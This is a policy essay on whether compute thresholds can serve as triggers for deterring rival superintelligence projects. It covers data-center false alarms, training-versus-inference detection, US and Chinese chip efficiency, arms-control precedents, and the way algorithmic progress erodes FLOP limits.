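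Companies now spend so much that a foreign analyst could easily suspect a national program. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, 84 percent more than in 2024, and Quartz (2026) cites a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. The research firm BloombergNEF reports that the 14 largest listed data center operators are expected to spend about $750 billion. In June, Epoch AI found that five of the biggest spenders would soon invest more cash than their operations bring in. These companies may simply expect demand for AI services to keep growing, but their financial accounts would look similar if they were racing to build superintelligence.

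Chinese analysts could just as easily mistake Stargate, a commercial venture, for a government crash program, because its size and geographic spread are about what they would expect from one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes it as a $500 billion venture by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with seven American sites and more than 9 GW of capacity projected by 2029.

A data center's power supply could also mislead an observer. The seven largest campuses on the Uptime Institute's list plan to generate 45 GW on site, off the public grid, while many grids are under heavy strain. But a private power plant also protects a data center from sabotage of its grid connection. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its AI projects against attack and refuses to negotiate, other states can take this to confirm hostile intent. A company that built its own plant only to avoid waiting for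 a grid connection might therefore appear to be preparing to withstand sabotage.

### Halls that can train or serve

Any of these sites could switch between training a frontier model and serving customers, and Epoch AI warns that one site may run many jobs at once or have several users.

A data center's owner is weak evidence of what its chips are used for. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. Globaia (2026) republishes Epoch AI's site records, including Epoch AI's confidence in each entry. OpenAI is listed as only a "speculative" user of two halls that the cloud company CoreWeave operates in Georgia and Norway. A Microsoft site in San Antonio has no listed user.

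In a December 2025 satellite image of Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in northern China, Epoch AI's analysts noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so they concluded that those chillers were off and the others were running. They could not tell from this exterior evidence what the chips were doing.

### Arnold's two errors

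In his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM is prone to both false positives and false negatives. In his example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American intelligence notices the stockpiling, and officials conclude that China is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans. China may then retaliate. In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

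*Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for measures to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services. Arnold doubts either government would make the distinction accurately and in time, and he expects fear to make the errors worse. A government that suspects its rival has made a breakthrough can wait for better evidence or attack, and waiting may seem riskier if the breakthrough would let the rival dominate it. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to strike first.

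The cloud example is less clear-cut than Arnold suggests, because China could later switch the chips in a national cloud service to training. An attack on those chips would be a mistake if the trigger is meant to stop what a rival is doing now, but if it is meant to limit what a rival could do at short notice, the cloud service itself would be enough to set it off. The United States would then be threatening war over ordinary commerce, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

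Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, model architectures and data efficiency as well as compute, chips and data centers. This would help agencies avoid false negatives such as the missed architecture. But photographs don't show the extra indicators, so agencies would have to rely largely on spies or published research to track them.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM's talks, graduated threats and verification would reduce the risk.

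A frightened government could attack a data center even if no doctrine required it, but that doesn't show that a compute trigger would improve matters. When a site is ambiguous, a government that has promised to act at 1 GW must either act on weak evidence or let its rival conclude that the threat was empty. Without an announced trigger, it could ignore the site without embarrassment. Talks and verification might offset this pressure, but a numerical threshold alone would not.

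### Why most flagged sites could be innocent

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the evidence is fairly good, because bids for dominance are rare among large data centers. Suppose 60 of a rival's sites exceed the threshold and one of them is a bid. A test that catches 95 percent of bids but also flags 10 percent of ordinary sites would, on average, raise about six false alarms and at most one correct one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how accurate a real test would be.

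On average, the test flags 0.95 bids and 5.9 ordinary sites (10 percent of 59). The chance that a flagged site is a bid is therefore:

0.95 / (0.95 + 5.9) ≈ 14 percent

A government that attacked a flagged site would hit an ordinary one about six times out of seven. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged site is a bid | Chance of missing a bid that exists |
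|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% |
| 120 sites exceed the threshold | 7% | 5% |
| There is only a 10% chance that any of the 60 sites is a bid | 1.6% | 5% |
| The government acts only if a second, independent test of equal accuracy also flags the site | 60% | 10% |

Doubling the number of ordinary sites halves the value of an alarm, so commercial construction weakens the trigger even if the test stays just as accurate. The third row is probably closer to peacetime, when a government doesn't know whether its rival is attempting a bid. If the rival isn't attempting one, the test still flags six of its 60 sites on average.

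A second test helps a great deal, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Tests based on cooling equipment and electricity use would often be wrong about the same sites, because a busy site that serves customers needs plenty of both. With a single test, a government that wanted 90 percent of its flags to be correct could flag only about one ordinary site in 560.

The calculation also requires a count of ordinary sites, which is harder to get for China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Greater Beijing and Shanghai are among the world's largest markets for cloud data centers, so China must have many more. American analysts who underestimated the number of ordinary sites would trust each alarm too much.

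Leaders might attack even if they understood all this. If a flagged site has a 14 percent chance of being a real bid, the odds that it is innocent are about six to one. A leader would therefore still favor an attack if they thought missing a bid was more than six times as bad as attacking an ordinary site. Arnold expects governments to see a missed bid as a threat to their existence, which would push the ratio well above six. But attacking a nuclear power's data center could start a war that is just as dangerous, and a milder response would make a mistake less harmful.

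The example also assumes both sides agree on what a bid is. Arnold says all the major American AI companies have named artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as their goal, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies are planning for AI systems that do AI research on their own. A Chinese analyst could reasonably count every large site these companies use as part of a bid, including the ones that mostly run chatbots, and better satellite images wouldn't settle the disagreement over what counts.

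### Telling training from inference

Training and inference place different demands on a data center's network. A conventional training run needs fast links across the whole cluster because its chips must stay synchronized. To serve customers, an operator usually runs many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips that has little need to communicate with the other groups. An inspector could tell which arrangement a site has by tracing the cables, but satellite images don't show them. Records of switch purchases might reveal a fast network, but a company that wants to be able to use its chips for either purpose would buy one anyway.

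Power use is another clue to whether a site is training a model or serving customers. During training, chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, which can make a site's power consumption rise and fall within seconds. When a site serves customers, consumption follows demand and tends to change more gradually over the day. An observer would need detailed electrical measurements to see the difference, and those usually belong to the operator or the utility.

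A cheating operator could smooth out the fluctuations in power use with batteries, or by having waiting chips perform useless calculations. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chips' work by power use might still become feasible if verifiers had temporary access to the operator's code. The verifiers could then record how known jobs behave on those machines and compare later measurements with the recordings, though a state that allowed this would already be cooperating.

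Internet traffic is easier to intercept than electrical measurements, but a training run at a single site produces little of it. Heavy traffic to and from customers shows that a site is serving them, but the site might also be training a model. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its computation is inference.

Field tests of outside observation have mostly addressed easier questions than whether a data center is doing training or inference. The thermal surveys by SatVu and SynMax distinguished working from idle equipment, and Clymer's classifier only recognized data centers by their appearance. Observers also gain little when training is done over the internet, because runs such as Covenant-72B need only small uploads.

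A rival could declare what each site does. Declarations are easy to make, and they give investigators something specific to check, such as the share of chips that serve customers. But a government planning a secret AI project would lie, so a declaration is useful only to the extent that investigators can check it.

Inspection is the most reliable method but needs the most cooperation. Inspectors could count the chips, examine the network and check the operator's records. Scher and Thiergart also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which verifiers would compare with the declared work, or it could restrict which other chips the AI chip connects to. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They said most of the techniques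 they reviewed still needed years of research, but physical access could often replace them.

Without cooperation, the best way to learn what a site is doing is probably to recruit or interview someone who works there. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. A hostile intelligence service would have to rely on informants and hacking. Arnold thinks this is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. He also warns that a spy who steals information to check a project's purpose may look just like one who is stealing the technology. Espionage that prevents a false alarm in the spying country could therefore cause one in the country being spied on.

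The 10 percent false alarm rate in the example looks too low for an observer who has only exterior evidence. Without an informant, an intercepted message or an inspection, that observer would have little basis for clearing a large commercial site of suspicion.

### A state project inside a commercial fleet

A government could also hide a bid in known data centers. At the two rates used for earlier conversions, a 10^27 FLOP run lasting 90 days would need between 130,000 and 325,000 H100s, or 9 to 22 percent of the compute at Colossus 2. Average power consumption is usually well below capacity, so a site that size could probably host such a run without drawing an unusual amount of power. The remaining chips would keep serving customers, and that traffic would help conceal the run.

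A cluster's size is easier to hide in a shared building. Globaia's records show that SpaceXAI has about 12,400 chips in an Atlanta data center that it shares with other tenants. Epoch AI couldn't work out SpaceXAI's share from the cooling equipment, because the equipment serves the other tenants too. It learned the number of chips from a press report on documents that the company had submitted to a local development authority. A secret government project would be unlikely to submit such documents.

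AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. Beijing could therefore use their chips without building anything. Washington could rent or requisition capacity from American cloud companies. In either case, the site would have crossed any plausible threshold while it was an ordinary business, long before the project began. If the rival had decided not to respond then, the site's size would give it no new reason to respond later.

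Exempting commercial sites from a trigger would remove most false alarms, but each government would then know that it could put a secret project at a commercial site without setting off the trigger. This weakens the case for an exemption. Without one, however, the trigger applies to nearly every large data center in both countries.

### Raising the threshold

A government could reduce false alarms by raising its threshold. Suppose that in the earlier example only 10 of the 60 sites exceeded the new threshold, and the bid had an even chance of being among them. The test would then flag about one ordinary site instead of six, and the chance that a flagged site was the bid would rise from 14 to 33 percent. But the chance of missing the bid would rise from 5 percent to more than 50 percent, because the government would no longer examine the other 50 sites.

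Even that overstates how well the higher threshold would work, because a state that knew the threshold would build just below it. A site with slightly less than 1 GW of IT power and the same chips as Abilene would hold about 1.24 million H100-equivalents. These could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 24 days at the slower of the two rates. A 100 MW threshold would cover this site, but also dozens of ordinary ones.

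Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the projects it is meant to detect. To reduce both errors, the government would need better evidence about what happens inside the buildings. False alarms would also increase again as companies build larger sites. Epoch AI expects five sites to exceed 1.5 GW by 2028, so a 1 GW threshold that catches two commercial campuses today would catch at least five by then.

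## Unequal chips and the fairness of a common line

A power threshold also permits different amounts of compute in different countries, because some chips need more electricity than others for the same work. A megawatt of IT power at Abilene, for example, supports about 2.6 times as much compute as one at Huawei's Horinger site. A state can announce a trigger without its rival's consent, but the threat works only if the rival complies. Chinese leaders would have little reason to respect a line that allowed them less than half as much compute as the United States.

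### The 2025 systems and their successors

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared Huawei's newest system at the time with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system had 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as one of the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack. Huawei's 384 chips together delivered 300 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second) at 16-bit precision, against about 180 for Nvidia's system. Huawei's system also had 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read stored data.

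But the CloudMatrix drew 4.1 times as much power, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the second ratio at 2.3. Patel and colleagues thought the extra power mattered little in China, which had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. In their view, China was short of chips, so it made sense to use more electricity to make up for that.

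The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the 2026 successors. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and Rubin's is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead per chip will reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

| Chip | Peak speed at 4-bit precision (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | 8,192 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 8 | 72 |
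| Nvidia Rubin | About 35 | 22 | 72 |

Vendors' numbers can make the gap look wider. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for a Rubin chip doing inference, which would make it 25 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that matching one chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, takes 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's figures imply nearly seven. The choice of precision and Blackwell model probably explains much of the difference, and negotiators would have to agree on both.

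Memory is a particular weakness for Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them a cheaper version, the 950PR, with only 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, since that stage depends less on memory speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made this choice because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

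Huawei is most competitive in networking, though the evidence comes largely from Huawei itself. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) gives the full system's rating as 8 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which is just the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) reports that the version Huawei took to a Shanghai conference in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full number. By September, Huawei was saying that the system had entered large-scale commercial use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Epoch AI lists the 8,192-chip version for the last quarter of 2026.

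A larger group of chips isn't necessarily better. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's design, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how severe the congestion gets. Its software is also less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. A limit based on peak speed would count computing power that China's developers can't yet fully use.

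Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include the Ascend 950's power consumption, so the 2025 ratio is still the best starting point. That ratio is fairly close to the 2.6-fold difference between Horinger and Abilene.

### One example under three limits

Suppose that American sites get the same compute per megawatt as Abilene and that China needs 2.3 times the power for the same computation. Suppose also that an American chip is 3.2 times as fast as a Chinese one, as in the 2025 systems. The three limits below are then about equally strict for the United States.

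| Common limit per site | United States | China | Chinese compute as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of IT power | 124,000 H100-equivalents | 54,000 H100-equivalents | 43% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents of speed | 81 MW | 185 MW | 100% |
| 50,000 chips | 126,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents | 31% |

Under the power limit, an American site could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about eight months at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. A Chinese site would need about 18 months, even with equally good software. With the 2.5 ratio from Patel and colleagues, China's share would be 40 percent instead of 43 percent.

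The speed limit allows each country the same peak compute, but the Chinese site needs more than twice the power and cooling, so satellites can find it more easily. It also needs more chips and floor space. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would cover 64,000 square meters, according to Notebookcheck, which is enough for 64 of the 8,192-chip systems. At their rated speed, these would supply about 260,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Abilene's total. The difference in power use would also let the United States hide more compute. A site that stayed below 10 MW of IT power could hold 12,400 H100-equivalents with American chips but only 5,400 with Chinese ones.

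A wrong guess about the chips could also make compliance look like a violation. An observer who assumed that the 185 MW Chinese site had Abilene's chips would credit it with 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the limit. A speed limit is therefore fair in principle, but each side has to know which chips the other is using.

The chip limit is the worst of the three for China, and newer chips make it worse. A Chinese site with Ascend 950s would have about 15 percent of the peak speed of an American site with the same number of B300s, and about 6 percent if the American site used Rubin chips.

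American negotiators could fairly complain about the speed limit too. For the same 4-bit speed, Ascend 950DTs have about 3.4 times the memory bandwidth of B300s. Generating text depends heavily on bandwidth, so a Chinese site at the limit might be able to serve more users, or run more AI researchers, than an American one. A limit that accounted for memory as well as speed would be fairer, but more complicated and even harder for an outside observer to check.

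### What new chips do to each limit

Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Nvidia also claims up to ten times for inference with one model. Both figures come from Nvidia rather than independent measurement, and they may not apply to training. But if the lower claim held for training and Chinese efficiency didn't change, China would need about 12 times as much power for the same computation, so a common power limit would leave it with 8 percent of American compute. This is an extreme case, because Huawei's chips will surely improve as well.

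A limit on computing speed would still allow both sides equal compute, but more efficient chips would let them use smaller data centers. Chips 5.4 times as efficient would cut the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents from 81 MW to 15 MW, close to the size at which data centers become hard to recognize. American sites would reach that size first, so China would have trouble finding them while its own were still easy to find.

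How quickly a limit on the number of chips loosens depends on which chips each company releases and when. Huawei expects its first Ascend 960 chips in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and says they will be about twice as fast as the 950, according to Global Times. If so, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960, compared with 17.5 times as fast as the 950.

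Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting individual pieces of silicon, and later renamed the same hardware the NVL72, counting packages that each contain two pieces. A change like that could double a country's allowance under a treaty that limited chips.

### What export rules do to the comparison

The 2.3 ratio is calculated as if China used only Chinese chips, which is far from true. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. US export rules therefore affect how much compute China could have under a given power limit.

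The rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies. The United States and the Netherlands also block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 US rules have banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect China's own chip industry, so the approval is a poor guide to how many H200s China has received. China's known legal purchases consist largely of the much slower H20 and graphics cards that fall just under the rules' limits. Renting abroad was the largest channel for obtaining chips, though the November rule on remote access may shrink it.

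An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and about the same rated power. A Chinese site with 100 MW of H200 servers would have about 78,500 H100-equivalents, or 63 percent of what the American site in the example has. With Huawei's 2025 system, it would have 43 percent. Washington could raise or lower China's share by allowing or blocking H200 sales, without changing the agreed limit. Beijing could also lower it by telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

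A speed limit is less sensitive to export rules, since a slower chip counts for less toward the limit. The rules would still determine whether China could get enough chips to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia produces 23 million.

An agreement would have to specify whether chips rented to foreigners count toward the owner's limit or the user's. Huawei, for example, planned to begin offering its Ascend 950 clusters to cloud customers outside China on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

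### Who gains from an equal ceiling

A common ceiling could preserve or eliminate the American advantage. The table starts from the earlier estimates of 14.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2.8 million that China can use, including chips it rents abroad.

| Rule for each country | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 14.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 to 1 |
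| Keep existing chips and add 1 million H100-equivalents | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 14.5 million | 14.5 | 2.8, free to grow | 5.2 to 1 at first |
| Ceiling of 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The ceiling of 14.5 million H100-equivalents is legally the same for the United States and China, but at Huawei's 2026 rate of production China would need about 13 years to reach it, ignoring imports and worn-out chips. In practice, this would be close to a freeze for the rest of the decade. It might not last much longer, because Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. The ceiling of 1 million would require the United States to give up 93 percent of its stock and China 64 percent, immediately eliminating the American lead in hardware.

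A low ceiling on training runs has a similar effect, because even a country with poor chips can reach it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think racing is more dangerous. The draft would still let people use current AI applications, so American companies would presumably keep benefiting from the stronger models they have already trained, but they would lose the chance to extend their lead with bigger ones.

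An American government that believed it was in a race would probably find that unacceptable. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Sacks was talking about the race in general, but the objection applies directly to a low ceiling. American officials might also object, though this is an inference, that an equal ceiling would throw away the advantage that years of export controls were meant to create.

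China's likely objections also have to be inferred, mainly from what its government and companies have done. Huawei said in September 2025 that it aimed to meet China's demand for computing by building very large systems using whatever manufacturing processes were available on the mainland. A common limit on power or chip numbers would block that strategy. Chinese officials could argue that the United States had first denied them efficient chips and was now penalizing them for using inefficient ones. They would object to a freeze because it would make a temporary shortage permanent. Beijing's instruction to hold off on H200s suggests that it wouldn't accept American chips as adequate compensation, since Washington could stop the supply.

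The two governments would therefore have reason to prefer different units. The United States does best with a limit on chips or power, or with a freeze, while China does best with a limit on speed that is low enough for its own factories to reach.

### Tonnage and launchers

Rival powers have negotiated over unlike forces before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by total tonnage, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The negotiators first had to define a ton, and they used "standard displacement", which left out fuel so that navies whose ships had to cross oceans weren't at a disadvantage for carrying more of it.

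Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. This concession, which had nothing to do with tonnage, made the unequal ratio tolerable for a while. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that several parties had by then broken the treaty in spirit or outright.

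The tonnage limits also changed what navies built. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches but didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed by building cruisers right up to the cap. Some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded the tonnage limit, though their governments declared otherwise. A limit on FLOP/s per site could similarly lead each country to build many sites just under the line.

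The US-Soviet interim agreement of 1972, part of the SALT I talks, froze the number of missile launchers because silos and submarines were visible to satellites. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. American negotiators could accept fewer because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without exceeding their launcher limits. A limit on the number of chips would have the same flaw, because a faster chip does more computation but still counts as one chip.

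The US Senate also objected to the unequal totals and demanded that any future treaty give the two sides equal numbers, even though their forces differed. An AI agreement that allowed China 230 MW for every 100 MW in the United States would give the two countries equal compute in the example above, but American politicians would have to defend a ratio that looked like a Chinese advantage.

START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, but it used counting rules to calculate the warhead total. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and most Soviet ones counted as eight but could carry up to 16. The discounts reflected the view that slow bombers were less useful than missiles for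 a surprise attack. They also let each side keep more warheads than its official total by putting them on bombers. The H100-equivalent is also a counting rule, and it would favor whichever country had chips that performed better than their rated speed.

These units lasted because the weapons changed slowly. The naval treaty ran for about 14 years and required two years' notice to leave. Finke recommends only four months' notice for a compute agreement, since the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. Chip efficiency can also change within a single product generation. Suppose the United States moved to Rubin, with its claimed 5.4-fold improvement, while China doubled its efficiency. China's 230 MW would then provide 37 percent as much compute as America's 100 MW, and the two governments would have to renegotiate the ratio.

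## How algorithmic efficiency weakens a fixed threshold

Training methods improve as well as chips. A developer with better algorithms or better data can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a limit stated in FLOP loosens over time even if everyone counts the FLOP correctly. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it will be:

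compute needed = C / r^t

Published estimates of r range from below 2 to about 60. The table applies three of them to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training run in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. Today that number is about 33,000.

| Yearly factor r | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
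|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 60 | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the run would soon fit into a site well below 10,000 H100s, the size at which outsiders can find a typical data center. Barnett argues that developers at monitored sites can then train dangerous models without crossing the threshold, and that others can train them on clusters too small to monitor. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their 10^24 FLOP limit will probably be more capable, potentially much more, by the time a treaty takes effect.

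### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most widely cited estimate, a yearly factor of about 3, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It fits a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a yearly factor of 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still bases its figure of 2 to 6 on a 2024 study.

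The 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, he accepts that correcting this assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standardized tests) into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that:

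capability score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using 12 models from three generations of its Llama series. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept its old methods would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to match one year's gain.

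The estimated yearly factor depends heavily on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates measure how quickly followers can catch up. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach it. Across levels, this fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60. Followers can learn from the models they are chasing, and Scher counts that help as progress. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew had benefited from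 it directly.

Tracking the model that uses the least compute makes the result sensitive to outliers. The longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for individual score levels that range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The trend line behind the highest rate starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher doesn't believe that a week of better algorithms explains the difference. The rate for that level stays very high even without Grok 3.

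Ho and colleagues tried a similar calculation in an appendix and got a median of 10, with a range from 2 to 400. They judged this method less reliable than their main one. Scher replies that the main method depends on only 12 models. Neither data set is large enough to settle the argument.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so extra inference compute makes up for some of the reduction in training compute.

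Scher's overall estimate for the year ahead was a 20-fold reduction in the compute needed, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter who considered his method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year. Ho's best guess in 2026, counting both pretraining and post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

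Controlled experiments give lower numbers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Han trained small models using public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the period. Better data alone improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better models alone by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han expect their yearly figure to be too low for frontier models, because some improvements help only in larger runs and they didn't test synthetic data.

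Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of efficiency gains, each a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Two are for training and the third is for running a finished model, so only the first two belong in the formula.

A government choosing a trigger would have to plan for this whole range. If r is 2, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. If r is 50, it will take 4 × 10^22. Both rates lie within Ho's 80 percent interval, and the resulting compute requirements differ by a factor of more than 600.

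### Gains that depend on scale

The formula uses the same r for every size of training run, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that large runs gain more from algorithmic improvements than small ones. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. At that scale, these improvements and others whose effects they took from the literature together made training less than 100 times more efficient, whereas the 2024 paper implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

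The gap narrows at larger scales, mostly because the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over the older LSTM design as compute grows. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain in the experiments at 6.3-fold for 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical compute budget in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of this gain.

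The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the study's total as 6,930-fold, probably from another version, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

The measured rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, with no yearly gain. Some of the gains that analysts attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from using more compute, and a state that stopped enlarging its training runs wouldn't get those gains.

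If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the compute needed for a capability can't keep falling at the same rate until a handful of chips is enough. This would help a compute trigger, because hidden clusters would benefit less from new algorithms than the largest sites would. But the runs in these experiments are tiny by the standards of arms control. A single H100 completes 10^18 FLOP in about 17 minutes at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. At the same rate, 16 of them complete 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, nearly 40 times the budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train models with far more compute than the range in which they measured weak gains. It might still benefit less than a site with a million H100s, but their experiments can't show by how much.

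A lack of scale may also limit the discovery of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A state that kept all its runs small might therefore find fewer of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to exploit them. It adds, however, that researchers under a lasting limit might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A FLOP trigger would encourage research into how to do this.

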